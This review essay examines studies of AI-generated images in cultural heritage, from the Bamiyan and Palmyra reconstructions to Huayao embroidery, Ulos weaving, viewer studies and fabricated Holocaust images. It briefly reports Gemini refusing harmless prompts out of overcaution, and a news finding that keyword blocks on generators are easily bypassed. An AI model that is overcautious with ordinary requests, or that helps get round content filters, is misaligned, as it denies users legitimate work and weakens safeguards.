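Dividing 59 by 75 gives 0.79. A score of 0.85 or more makes an image an "exemplar", 0.75 to 0.84 means "minor revision", and anything lower means "major revision". Both images therefore need only minor revision, although image B earned 56% of the points for authenticity.

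An image with full marks in the other three categories would need only 7 of the 25 authenticity points to reach the same band. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to put evidence ahead of appearance. The researchers could fix it by setting a minimum authenticity score.

The rule for missing evidence can also raise a score. Reviewers mark anything they can't assess as "N/A", and the calculation leaves it out. Suppose that 10 of the 25 authenticity points depend on the face and gesture, and that image B scored 2 of them. If the reviewers decide that the evidence is too poor to judge either feature, image B's score becomes 57 out of 65, or 0.88, which makes it an exemplar. Leaving out what nobody can judge is fair, but the published score should then come with a note of which parts of the statue it covers.

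### What the Bamiyan experts found

No image reached the top band. The strongest consistently scored between 0.75 and 0.84, even though the workflow started with a generator rated 9.2 out of 10 for historical detail.

The experts named the geometry of the niche, the proportions and adherence to Gandharan conventions as the main reasons to trust an image. Drapery, hair and parts of the face remained inconsistent. Typical signs of a poor reconstruction included artificial symmetry and a modern look. The separation between the head and the bun of hair on top improved most clearly, with the average score rising by 0.13, a moderate effect.

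The niche probably did better than the robe because part of it still exists, and a prompt can state its width in metres, which software can then check. The robe is harder to describe in words, even with photographs. The low marks for the face can't reflect a mismatch with the original features, because there was no record of them. The experts could only judge whether a face suited the period and region.

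Arzomand and colleagues say that HARF consistently matched the evidence better than unstructured prompts did, but they don't report scores for images made from unstructured prompts. They also found that the rankings were robust to changes in the rubric's weights and to repeated resampling of the data. Resampling can show that a result doesn't depend on any one of the five experts, but not whether other experts would have agreed with them.

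### Testing the method on another monument

Arzomand and colleagues call HARF transferable to other sites, but they tested this only on the wording of the template, without generating or rating any images. They replaced the Bamiyan terms with terms for other monuments and asked reviewers whether the result was still clear. The reviewers found it readable and traceable.

The substituted terms contain errors that such a test can miss, because a template can be clear and still describe the wrong building. They identify the monument as the Temple of Bel at Palmyra, Syria, but place it in a Hindu temple complex with Khmer symbolism, which seems to come from a separate example, Preah Vihear in Cambodia. They also give the building material as Roman concrete with a limestone veneer, whereas the follow-up, which draws on the main architectural study of the temple, gives it as locally quarried limestone.

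Arzomand and Kalganova did test images in that follow-up. They filled in the template again for the Temple of Bel, which Islamic State destroyed in 2015, and 32 members of the first Bamiyan panel rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Feature | Average rating | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Corinthian columns | 3.47 | 50% |
| Overall structure | 3.28 | 47% |
| Proportions of podium, staircase and colonnade | 3.22 | 47% |
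| Remaining columns, walls and roofline | 2.88 | 34% |
| Reliefs, inscriptions and surface detail | 2.47 | 19% |

The reliefs scored significantly lower than everything else. When the panel compared successive attempts at a relief with a photograph of a real one, 18 of the 32 members chose "none of the iterations are historically accurate". Further prompting seems to have improved the decoration more than the content, since more people saw improvement in the background architecture and jewellery than in the inscriptions and iconography.

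Much as at Bamiyan, large, measurable forms came out better than carved detail. Arzomand and Kalganova point out that the prompt gave exact measurements for the columns but described the reliefs only in general terms. They can't tell whether the gap comes from the prompt, the difficulty of the carvings or the available documentation.

The columns may also have done well for a reason unrelated to HARF. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, tested five generators with 30 short prompts for architectural styles and elements, making four images per prompt with each generator. Two architectural historians judged 95% of the Corinthian capitals accurate but only 5% of the Doric and Ionic ones. The generators often put the carved leaves of a Corinthian capital on the much plainer Doric type. If generators draw Corinthian capitals by default, a Corinthian temple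 is an easy test, and a Doric one would show more clearly whether the prompt template helps.

The historians accepted 42% of the 600 images. Styles common in architectural history averaged 2.05 accurate images out of four, compared with 0.76 for rare styles. These images date from January 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current generators. The bias toward ornament is still a useful warning, because added decoration can make a plain building look more impressive but less accurate.

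The Palmyra study leaves most of HARF untested at another site. Twenty of the 32 raters had little or no familiarity with the temple, so they relied largely on the briefing and photographs supplied with the questionnaire. The study had no second panel of site specialists, no geometric screening and no full calculation of the sufficiency index. Arzomand and Kalganova claim only that the template and questionnaire can be reused. They suggest treating HARF as a way to diagnose weak points in generated images, which fits the evidence better than calling it a method of reconstruction.

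### Generated rooms in the Forbidden City

A surviving building makes errors easier to measure. Wei, Liu and Jia used Juanqinzhai, a richly decorated retreat that the Qianlong Emperor had built in Beijing's Forbidden City in the 1770s. They generated more than 200 interiors with Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts based on the functions of the spaces. For comparison, they had historical archives and a detailed 3D model made in SketchUp.

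The generated rooms had systematic errors of 6.5% to 40.6%. They were too deep, their partitions were out of proportion and parts of the ceiling were too small. Researchers usually calculate such an error by dividing the difference between the generated and the reference size by the reference size. For example, a partition that should take up 30% of a wall but takes up 42% has an error of 40%.

Depth is the hardest of these to measure from a picture, because a wide-angle view makes any room look deeper. The researcher has to view the reference model from the same position and with the same field of view as the picture. Otherwise, part of the error comes from the imaginary camera rather than the room.

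Even the smallest error in this study is more than twice HARF's upper tolerance of 3%. This suggests how inaccurate a generator's dimensions can be when a user describes what a room is for but doesn't specify its size. The comparison doesn't show that HARF's images were better, since its researchers put measurements in their prompts and screened out bad results.

Wei and colleagues interpret the errors as a bias towards spectacle over structure. They also checked the images' meaning against the record and found exaggerated ornament and mixtures of styles from different cultures, which they attribute to the training data. A viewer who notices only that the room looks grand and Chinese would miss both problems.

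In the proposed workflow, the generator produces a range of ideas, experts correct them, and the corrected design becomes part of a historic building information model (HBIM). An HBIM is a 3D record in which each component, such as a beam or a screen, can carry information about its dimensions, material and sources. A picture can't hold that information, so when the design moves to HBIM, someone has to decide, for example, how thick a partition is and on what evidence.

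When experts find an error in a HARF image, the researchers revise the prompt and generate the image again instead of repairing it by hand. This preserves a clear record of what the generator produced, but the new image may fix the robe and get the niche wrong. Direct correction gives the expert more control and leaves a human decision that others can question. For a room with good measurements, correcting a model is probably the better choice. But someone who already has an accurate model can render the room from it directly, so it is unclear what the generator adds. The generator is more useful for the parts that the sources leave open, where nobody can calculate a percentage error.

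### Where specialists agree and disagree

Specialists judge an image most reliably when it contradicts a source. A surveyor who says the niche is too shallow can point to a drawing that a colleague can check. If five experts approved of the Buddha's face, their agreement would show that it suits Gandharan sculpture, but not that this statue ever had it. The redrawn museum objects raised the same difficulty, because an image can fit the type of object without matching the particular one.

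Judgements of style can differ even when there are plenty of originals. In *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?*, Deliège, Marlot and colleagues (2025) asked three specialists in art history and visual semiotics to compare real paintings with Midjourney v6 imitations. The test covered ten painters and five movements, including Cubism and Impressionism. The specialists rated both sets on nine scales, such as sharp to blurred and symmetrical to asymmetrical. The researchers used the differences to class the imitations as excellent, fair, stereotyped or bad.

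The three experts disagreed strongly, although two of them sometimes gave similar ratings. A lack of sources can't explain this, since museums hold many Impressionist paintings, and the scales were more specific than "historical authenticity". If experts differ this much on whether a Monet imitation is blurred enough, a panel of five could easily differ on the historical authenticity of a 7th-century robe.

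Arzomand and colleagues name the statistics they used to measure agreement between experts in the Bamiyan study but don't report the results. Without them, a score of 0.79 could mean that all five experts found an image fairly good, or that three rated it highly and two thought it was badly wrong. A museum would want to know which, and would learn more from the two objections than from the average.

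Experts can also agree on a fault but disagree about how to fix it. *IMPACT* (2026) simulates a household in Pompeii with AI-generated characters who talk and move around. Experts who reviewed it remarked that the dialogue sounded more Victorian or Shakespearean than Roman. One proposed basing scenes on specific historical texts. Another wanted either untranslated Latin or openly modern speech, with no attempt at a Roman voice in between. The choice depends on what the simulation is for, so no source can settle it.

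The Bamiyan rubric gives 15 points for cultural sensitivity, but Arzomand and colleagues acknowledge that their panels under-represented local and descendant communities and religious practitioners. Most people in the valley today are Muslims, and the older ones may remember the statue as part of the landscape. Buddhists elsewhere may see it as a sacred image, so the two groups could object to different things. Arzomand and Kalganova refer to a separate evaluation of the Bamiyan images with Afghan participants, but nothing comparable exists for their Palmyra images. Residents and Buddhists could score sensitivity themselves while surveyors score the niche. The two sets of scores would need to stay separate, because in a single total a well-proportioned niche could make up for a face that worshippers find offensive.

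## Studies with craftspeople and with viewers

When a craft is still practised, researchers can ask its makers whether generated designs look right, which is impossible with the sculptors of the Bamiyan Buddha. The makers can also try to produce the designs themselves. Other researchers have studied ordinary viewers, who usually know much less about the practice but are the audience for most reconstructions.

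### A model trained on Huayao cross-stitch

The Huayao are a small group within China's Yao minority who live in the mountains of Hunan province. They had a spoken language but no script, and the women recorded stories and hopes in cross-stitch on their wrap-around skirts. A skirt takes one to two years to make. The group's burial customs have left many old pieces underground, so few remain to learn from.

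In *Cultural Erosion or Innovation?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this style by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL, which means training the existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples. They collected 152 pictures of patterns from fieldwork, books and a digital museum, removed the colour and paired each picture with a description. The patterns are symmetrical, so they trained the model on one half of each and mirrored its output.

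They used a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is the grid of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner grids and $s$ sets how strongly the addition counts. Yuan and colleagues gave $B$ 64 columns and $A$ 64 rows. In a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, $W$ has about 1.6 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ together have about 164,000, a tenth as many. A desktop computer with a gaming graphics card was enough for the training.

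To compare the results with real patterns, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of those numbers in two sets of pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages for the real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the numbers vary together. Lower scores are better. Measured against half of the real patterns, the ordinary model scored 307.38, the fine-tuned model scored 119.91, and the other half of the real patterns scored 119.36.

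Yuan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model's images are visually very close to the originals. However, the model had trained on both halves. If it had reproduced the second half exactly, its FID would have been 119.36, almost the same as its actual score. The FID can't be used to distinguish a model that has learned a style from one that copies its examples, and it is also a rough estimate here because each half has only 76 pictures.

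### What the artisans said

Ten Huayao embroiderers then rated ten pictures, one by each model for each of five themes: fish, rat, tiger, dragon and snake. The researchers turned their spoken comments into points, from 1 for no resemblance to Huayao patterns to 5 for a strong one. These are the average scores on five of the six criteria:

| Criterion | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
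| Balance of black and white | 0.74 | 4.56 |
| Small patterns nested inside larger ones | 0.00 | 4.42 |
| Texture of the stitches | near 0 | above 4.4 |
| Recognisable subjects | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| Accurate symbols | near 0 | 2.20 |

Some of these averages are below the lowest score in the researchers' examples, so the scale must have included a zero that the paper doesn't explain. The differences in style are too large for this to change the overall result, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

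The ordinary model probably did better on recognisable subjects because it drew a plain tiger, whereas a Huayao tiger is covered in other motifs. The low score for symbols is more important, and Yuan and colleagues attribute it partly to LoRA, which may add too few weights to capture deeper meaning. They could test this by retraining all the model's weights on the same pictures and asking the artisans to rate the symbols again.

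A more likely explanation seems to be that training rewards the model for matching how pictures look and doesn't penalize a wrong symbol more than a misplaced leaf. Some of the rules also concern what a pattern is for, which a picture doesn't show. One embroiderer explained that the "dazi" flower motif has to appear on wedding skirts. A model that can draw the flower perfectly could still leave it off a wedding skirt.

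Interviews with two officially recognised masters of the craft and a discussion among six other embroiderers showed that artisans freely invent the main figures but are more reluctant to change the small filler patterns around them. One master said there was no such thing as a Huayao-style tiger and that she stitches the tigers she sees on television. The filler patterns include motifs that stand for the group itself, such as the eight-pointed flower and the stone flower, which is based on round patches of moss. The symbol score is therefore low on the part of the design that artisans least want to change.

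Most of the embroiderers liked the fine-tuned patterns. One admired a pair of dragons looking backwards but found their bodies too fat and the edges too empty, and said she could fix both while stitching. Yuan and colleagues link attitudes to skill, describing novices as typically neutral and the most proficient embroiderers as typically negative, but their own examples don't fit this well. The two people they quote as neutral have more than 20 and more than 40 years' experience. One master is quoted in both the positive group, where she praises the patterns, and the negative group, where she worries about her position and asks "what is there left for us to create?"

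The interviews were short, and the embroiderers were seeing such patterns for the first time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty may have hidden some negative attitudes. They also stopped recruiting raters after the tenth because opinions had converged. Stopping there is reasonable for a difference as large as that between 0 and 4.42, but not for finer comparisons.

### Three disconnections

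*Toward a culturally situated perspective* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by largely the same team in which artisans directed the generator instead of only judging its output. In the first phase, researchers turned ten artisans' spoken ideas into prompts for ChatGPT-4o. Two months later, eight of the artisans tried a fine-tuned system in three ways: describing a pattern in words, supplying a photograph, and building up a design from main figures to fillers. They then took some patterns home to embroider and met again a few days later.

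The researchers describe three ways the AI was disconnected from Huayao practice. One, semantic disconnection, is a failure to capture what an image means locally. When the prompt "dog" produced a Chihuahua, an artisan objected that it was a foreign dog. Other artisans complained about images of people who weren't wearing Huayao clothes, a rabbit that sat still instead of jumping or eating, and a sow that didn't lower her head towards her piglets.

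The processual disconnection concerns work in progress. Several artisans wanted help with designs they had started but couldn't continue. Given a picture of unfinished embroidery, the models produced additions that didn't fit, because they didn't account for how the existing parts related to each other or what the maker might do next.

The communal disconnection is that AI designs are generated outside the discussions in which women choose, change and pass on motifs. At home, the artisans removed lines that were impractical to stitch and changed proportions. Nearly all added signature motifs, such as the eight-petal flower or the stone flower, which brought the designs back within the tradition.

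These problems differ in how easily software could fix them. Using photographs of local animals and plants as input produced images closer to what artisans knew, so better input can solve at least some of the semantic problem. A newer model might continue an unfinished design more sensibly, but the study didn't test model performance systematically. The communal disconnection isn't specific to software, since a human designer who sends a finished drawing from the city is also absent from the discussion. One embroiderer in the 2025 study said that a new pattern lasts only if many people stitch it onto their skirts. By that standard, nobody can judge whether a pattern is authentic when it is first generated.

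Yuan and colleagues also see some value in the mistakes. Learners had learned how to compose a pattern but had rarely heard what would make one wrong, and most artisans struggled to define Huayao culture when asked. The foreign dog gave them something specific to object to, as bad images can in a rubric workshop.

The two studies are not independent. The same researchers carried out both in one community. The 2025 paper reports five officially recognised masters in the whole community, and five took part in the follow-up, so the groups almost certainly overlap. The researchers' long relationship with the community probably made people more open, but it may also have made them more polite.

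### Ulos motifs from Sumatra

Ulos is a handwoven cloth that the Batak people of North Sumatra, Indonesia, use in ceremonies. The loom limits which patterns are possible, a constraint that embroidery doesn't have. In July 2026, Simanjuntak, Purba and colleagues reported in *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* that they had fine-tuned two models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Protogen 3.4, to produce new Ulos motifs. They started with pictures of 88 motifs and increased the set to 299 by rotating, flipping, brightening and darkening them.

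Both models start from an existing motif and alter it. A strength setting, which the researchers varied from 0.65 to 0.85, controls how far the result may depart from the original. The training also includes an extra penalty. In simplified form, the model minimises

$$L=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2+\lambda\,\min_i d(\hat{x},x_i)$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting noise. In the second, $d(\hat{x},x_i)$ is the visual difference between the generated motif $\hat{x}$ and real motif $x_i$, the minimum picks out the closest of the 299 real motifs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The penalty discourages the model from drifting away from Ulos, but it is smallest when the model copies an existing motif, even though the project aims to create new designs.

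By the end of training, Protogen had an FID of about 21 and Stable Diffusion about 220. Protogen also had the higher Inception Score, about 7.8 compared with 3.9. This score, whose minimum is 1, rises when a classifier assigns each image to one class with high probability and different images to different classes.

The results of the later tests are less convincing. The setting that the researchers rate best had an FID of 54.2 but an Inception Score of 1.13, which suggests almost no variety in the images. In one test, Protogen scored exactly 58.8 at every guidance scale from 5 to 19. Simanjuntak and colleagues interpret this as stability, but changing the guidance scale should change the images at least slightly. An identical score suggests that the guidance scale had no effect or that they measured the same images each time.

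Three experienced weavers then assessed the motifs for structure, clarity and whether they could be woven by hand. They preferred Protogen, which also had the better FID score, at strengths of 0.65 to 0.75. They criticised several Stable Diffusion images for their vertical layout, which neither automatic score can detect. The weavers described horizontal alignment as a core feature of Ulos, and one pointed out that a vertical pattern would need extra spacers in the warp (the threads stretched on the loom) and would complicate the thread counting.

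The researchers' prompts had asked for a "symmetrical vertical layout" and "traditional vertical borders", so Stable Diffusion may have lost marks for following its instructions. The paper's conclusion also praises the vertical layout as intrinsic to Ulos. The weavers and the researchers may have meant different things by "vertical", perhaps because one group pictured the cloth on the loom and the other pictured it on display, but the paper doesn't discuss the contradiction. Showing the prompts to a weaver before generating any images would probably have revealed it.

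The Inception Score conflicted more directly with people's preferences. In the test where only the colours were supposed to change, it was highest for some of the Stable Diffusion settings, yet 28 of 30 local people who answered a questionnaire preferred Protogen's images. Of the 30, 20 also preferred Protogen for changes of structure and 29 for complex motifs. Most respondents knew Ulos at least moderately well. But they were choosing between two models, and the better of two images can still be a poor Ulos motif. Including real motifs in the comparison would have shown how far Protogen's images fell short of them.

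Simanjuntak and colleagues claim that fine-tuning can renew the tradition while preserving its "stylistic and symbolic integrity". The evidence supports the claim about style, at least for the images that the weavers picked out. The weavers' three criteria don't include meaning, though the researchers themselves warn that a small distortion can change a motif's symbolic value. They should therefore have asked whether the motifs kept their meaning.

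### Fine-tuning as a remedy

If generators misrepresent a culture because they were trained on too few examples of it, training them on more should help. The Huayao ratings are good evidence that this improves style. An ordinary model that had produced no nested patterns learned to produce convincing ones from 152 pictures. A detailed prompt based on evidence, like those used for Bamiyan, can state a measurement or a rule, but it could not easily convey the look of a whole craft.

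The same ratings are also the best evidence that fine-tuning is not a complete solution, because the symbols were still rated poorly. More data may not be available for a craft whose old pieces are buried in graves. A small dataset also doesn't represent all groups equally. Of the 88 Ulos motifs, 56 came from the Toba Batak, 24 from the Karo and only eight from the Simalungun, so a model for "Batak" cloth could obscure the differences between Batak groups.

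A trained model can also preserve one moment in a changing tradition. Huayao embroiderers simplified their patterns in the 1970s under the influence of line drawings by China's Han majority, then returned to older forms by the 1990s. A model trained in 1980 would have learned a style that the community later abandoned, so someone has to decide when to retrain a model and on which pieces.

Whoever holds the pictures and the model can make that decision. A digital platform, DiTenun, originally compiled the Ulos dataset from archives and work with weavers, and the university team added material from public collections and visits. Some of the Huayao pictures came from books and an online museum, and someone can train a model on pictures from either source without involving an embroiderer. A fine-tuned add-on is also a small file that is easy to copy.

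A handmade Huayao skirt costs about 20,000 yuan and a machine-woven one about 800. A factory could use a fine-tuned model to produce new "Huayao" patterns without paying anyone who knows the craft. Not all artisans see this as a threat. One with more than 40 years' experience looked forward to machine-woven skirts because stitching by hand is so slow.

Yuan and colleagues call for rules based on community authorisation and "data sovereignty" (a community's control over how others use its data), but leave the details to future work. At a minimum, artisans would need to be able to keep certain motifs out of the training set, decide who may use the model and share in any income. They would also need computers and technical support, which many local communities lack, as Yuan and colleagues recognise. Without these, the pictures would be "community data" only in the sense that they came from the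 community.

### A Tibetan picture book

*Can AI See the Unseen?* (2025) studies viewers rather than makers, comparing two versions of a children's picture book about Drolma, a Tibetan girl who helps her mother dye a *bangdian*, a striped apron. The Chinese model ERNIE wrote the story and produced one set of pictures. People drew the other set from the same story and prompts. The 38 viewers were students and teachers of art, design and computer science, and all used AI tools for more than ten hours a week.

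The generator made 20 candidates for each of seven scenes and three character portraits, and three researchers kept only the images they unanimously found consistent, technically sound and culturally recognisable. This selection favoured the generator in the comparison, and the results therefore apply to carefully selected AI images. The paper describes the artist as a professional illustrator in one place and the artists as graduate students in another, so it is unclear whose work the AI images were compared with.

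A camera tracked viewers' eyes as they looked at pairs of pictures, one hand-drawn and one AI-generated. They chose the more attractive picture in each pair, rated the cultural details and tried to identify the AI version. On average, they looked at cultural details in the hand-drawn pictures for 1.2 seconds longer than in the AI versions. The researchers take this as a sign of richer and more credible information, but people also look longer at things that puzzle them. In the family scene, the hand-drawn version scored 4.2 out of 5 for emotional depth and the AI version 2.9.

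Neither version was clearly more attractive overall. The AI pictures did better in colour and in some dramatic scenes, while the hand-drawn ones did better in others. The paper is inconsistent about which version of the scene about preparing materials was more attractive initially, so its ranking of individual scenes isn't reliable.

The AI pictures also contained many cultural errors:

- Drolma had stereotyped narrow eyes.
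- Tibetan robes closed on the wrong side.
- Buildings mixed in features from other ethnic groups.
- The dyers used chemical dyes instead of the traditional plant dyes.
- A scene apparently based on the Four Harmonious Animals, a Buddhist allegory about cooperation, had the elephant and the hare but not the monkey and the bird.

The paper treats the last two as failures of deeper knowledge. Both are serious, because the dyeing was the subject of the book and the allegory doesn't work without all four animals. But changes in the characters' clothes or features from page to page most helped viewers recognise the AI pictures. An artist who fixed only those changes would make the book more convincing but no more faithful to Tibetan culture.

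The study reports that experienced AI users identified 87% of the AI images and were more worried about cultural errors, while "novices" identified 42% and were more optimistic. It defines experienced users as those who used AI for more than ten hours a week, but all participants, including the "novices", had to meet that requirement to take part. The 42% is also below the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures. The evidence for an effect of experience is therefore weak, although the concerns that some viewers raised in interviews may well be sincere.

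The researchers conclude that cultural fidelity is the main predictor of acceptance. They describe something closer to perceived authenticity, since viewers preferred works that matched their own impression of Tibetan culture, with qualities such as "mystery", "sanctity" and "healing". Travel agencies would advertise the same qualities. An accurate picture of everyday Tibetan life, such as a family doing its accounts, could score badly because it lacks them.

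### Watching a literati gathering and joining one

For GatheringSense, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people but based their main analysis on 38 Chinese adults, leaving out four adults from other cultures and six children. Participants viewed 16 generated images and eight generated videos of four activities: calligraphy, poetry singing, the board game Go and pitch-pot. They also did the activities themselves in a room with props, music and a large curved screen. Of the 38 adults, 23 viewed the images and videos first and 15 did the activities first.

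Zhou and colleagues measured "cultural resonance" with a questionnaire about emotion, understanding and aesthetic interest. The average score was 4.74 after the images, 4.73 after the videos and 5.54 after the whole experience. Participants' ratings of how close they felt to literati gatherings rose from 3.00 to 4.66. The increase was 2.13 points among those who did the activities first and 1.35 among those who watched first.

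This is fairly good evidence that people felt closer to the practice by the end, but it is less clear how much of the increase came from taking part. Everyone did both, and those who started with the activities had already taken part when they rated the images. A group that only watched, for the same length of time, would have been a cleaner comparison. The novelty of an hour of games and music in a decorated room may also have contributed, and nobody checked whether the feeling lasted.

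Resonance and closeness don't measure accuracy either. To save time, participants played Gomoku instead of Go. Gomoku is a simpler game in which the aim is to get five stones in a row. One man still said that the politeness between players made the game feel like a kind of *li*, the Chinese idea of ritual propriety. He may have learned something true about manners at a gathering, even though the game was the wrong one.

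Participants ranked ink-wash pictures most helpful for understanding, followed by fine-brush painting, oil painting and cartoons. One found that the traditional styles matched how she already imagined ancient people, while another called oil painting "too Western". Ink-wash painting developed centuries after the Orchid Pavilion gathering, but it looks right because later artists used it for such scenes.

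Participants noticed hands in odd positions, objects passing through each other, and pitch-pot throws that defied physics in the videos. The children laughed at floating water. Anyone can spot these errors from everyday experience. In the interviews, no one made comparable complaints about a cup from the wrong century or guests taking turns in the wrong order, as one would expect from people who rated their own familiarity with the gatherings at 3.24 on average.

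Knowing that AI had made the videos also affected how participants dealt with the mistakes. One took away a rough impression and dismissed the details as "AI bugs". That seems a sensible way to watch, but it requires knowing which details are bugs. Another participant could work out what the faulty video was meant to show after trying pitch-pot.

### When perceived authenticity follows accuracy

The makers and viewers in these studies differ mainly in what they can check. Weavers noticed the vertical layout because they would have to set up the loom for it, and Huayao artisans noticed the dog because they knew the local dogs. Viewers without such knowledge relied on colour, consistency, physics and the style they associated with the past.

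*I Recall the Past* (2025) provides a more direct comparison because the same 20 people generated images of heritage they knew and heritage they didn't. They hesitated over the images of familiar heritage and kept adjusting them. They accepted images of unfamiliar heritage more readily, and those images more easily influenced their idea of the heritage. Some had also put general impressions of the place into their prompts, so the images could reproduce their own stereotypes.

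These studies suggest that perceived authenticity depends on accuracy only in details the viewer knows about. This conclusion is tentative because none of the studies showed people two versions of a picture that differed in a single cultural detail and then compared their judgments of authenticity with those of someone who knows the practice. Such a test would be easy to run. An embroiderer could supply a correct Huayao skirt and a version without the stone flower, and researchers could show each viewer one of the two.

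*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when art is unlabelled, people tend to think humans made the works they like, whatever the real source. The study can't show whether liking a work makes people think a human made it or the other way round. If this tendency also applies to heritage, visitors who enjoy a generated reconstruction may assume that an illustrator and an archaeologist worked on it.

### Separating the label from the content

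An "AI" label might correct that assumption, but it could also make people distrust an accurate image. Research on other kinds of content gives mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of UK adults and found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited wider consequences. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one that found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility, and notes that most of this work concerns text.

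When only some items carry a warning label, people find the rest more credible, according to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). A museum that labels half of its generated images could therefore make the other half more convincing. The paper also reports that most label experiments change the label but use content from a single source, usually human, so they can't show whether people also respond to the content itself.

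In May 2026, Wecker and Kuflik proposed an experiment in *Authenticity and Generative AI in Cultural Heritage* that would fill this gap for heritage. Participants would see material, such as object descriptions and reconstructed images, produced by a human, by AI, or by AI with an expert's review. Each kind would be labeled either "human" or "AI", whether or not the label was true. Participants would rate authenticity, trust and engagement, choose what to explore or share, and take a memory test.

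Invented average ratings for authenticity, from 1 to 7, show why all six combinations are useful:

| Actual source | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| AI | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| AI, reviewed by an expert | 5.4 | 4.5 |

A museum that labelled everything truthfully would see ratings of 5.6 for human work and 3.9 for AI work, a difference of 1.7. In the table, 0.9 of this difference comes from the label and 0.8 from the content, and expert review recovers 0.6 of the 0.8. If the label accounted for nearly all of the difference, better images would hardly help, and the museum would do better to explain how it had checked the images.

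The paper is a proposal without data, and no results seem to have appeared so far. Wecker and Kuflik want to know whether telling people that a curator has reviewed AI material reduces the effect of the label, but participants would see only "human" or "AI" and would not be told about the review. A third label, such as "AI, checked by a curator", would let the experiment test this.

The design also does not vary accuracy separately from source, although both human illustrators and AI generators can produce accurate or inaccurate work. Adding a correct and a deliberately flawed version of each item would double the number of combinations and require more participants, but it would show whether an "AI" label makes people better at finding errors or just more suspicious of everything.

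## AI images of the past in public circulation, and the response of heritage bodies

AI images of the past often circulate on social media without a label, or with a caption that presents them as old photographs. Nobody has a complete record of them, so the evidence consists of cases that people noticed and reported. These cases can show that a particular error reached the public, but not how common such errors are or whether they changed what people believe. The reported images are probably cruder than average, because convincing fakes attract few complaints.

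### Google's pause of Gemini

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini began posting its images of historical people. They included Black and Asian versions of America's founding fathers, a female pope, and German soldiers of 1943 shown as people of colour. Some critics, many of them conservatives, accused Google of rewriting history to suit its politics. Others were offended to see people of colour in Nazi uniforms. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

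The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. That August, Google began letting users generate images of people again with a newer model, starting with paying users.

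Developers rarely say publicly what caused an error like this. Google could also stop this one within days because it controlled the only system involved. This kind of fix isn't possible when people make images with many different tools and post them on somebody else's platform.

### Fabricated images of the Holocaust

*Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025), an article for the fact-checking service of the Australian news agency AAP, described a Facebook "history" page. One AI image on the page, captioned as the liberation of Auschwitz, showed well-dressed and well-fed prisoners, unlike the genuine photographs from 1945. The page also depicted Nancy Green, a former slave who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as a white woman.

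The Auschwitz image could easily pass a test for anachronisms, because it need not contain anything from another period. It misrepresents the prisoners' bodies and clothes, which showed what the camp had done to them. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, director of the Landecker Digital Memory Lab, which researches Holocaust memory, said such distortions give credence to Holocaust deniers.

That is a plausible danger, but nobody measured whether the image changed anyone's mind. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told AAP that people can't "unsee" images, citing the fake pictures of the pope in a white puffer jacket. But people can remember an image without believing it, and many who remember that picture know it is fake.

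The Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum also protested in 2025 about pages that posted invented pictures and stories of victims. That August, the BBC traced some of these posts to spammers in Pakistan who earned money from Facebook's payments for popular content. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed accounts the BBC had flagged, but for spam and similar abuses rather than for falsifying history.

Others make such images for political reasons. Mykola Makhortykh, who studies algorithms and AI at the University of Bern, told AAP about pro-Kremlin groups that used AI to show Second World War servicemen and women alongside soldiers from the invasion of Ukraine. Even if every uniform in such a picture were accurate, showing the soldiers together would misleadingly suggest that the two wars are the same struggle.

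Many generators block words such as "Hitler" and "Holocaust". The blocks are easy to get around. Wise reports that AAP needed only seconds to make a realistic picture of Hitler and Churchill embracing with popular free tools. Richardson-Walden also warned that heavy censorship of the Holocaust could make it "invisible" if people come to rely on AI for information. For the liberation of Auschwitz, at least, a chatbot could show the surviving photographs and film instead of refusing or inventing an image.

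### Nostalgic images of old Singapore

In her July 2026 Straits Times column, *The problem with nostalgic AI images of old Singapore*, Yeoh (2026) objects to images whose makers meant well. She describes finding what looked like a photograph of the Jurong Entertainment Centre, a shopping mall that closed in 2008. She recognised the façade and the cinema's sign, but the building looked too sleek, the greenery was the wrong shade and a motorcycle seemed pasted in.

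The image appeared on @sgtimetravel, an Instagram account run by Zhengquan Qin, who uses AI to edit and animate old photographs. Qin said he researches plausible colours and, where possible, checks them with older relatives. He limits animations to five seconds because longer ones start to include invented details. Simone Lam, who moderates a Facebook group about Singapore's heritage, said she colours black-and-white photographs partly to help older members see the details.

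Yeoh accepts that the people who make these images have good intentions. She objects that AI generates new pixels as well as adjusting those in an old photograph, so it rewrites the past even when the user wants to restore it. She calls the result a "double loss", in which a place first disappears and then survives only as a flattened version of itself. She also thinks the images' polished look implies that history has to fit a certain aesthetic to be worth remembering, which is close to what McKim calls "generic pastness".

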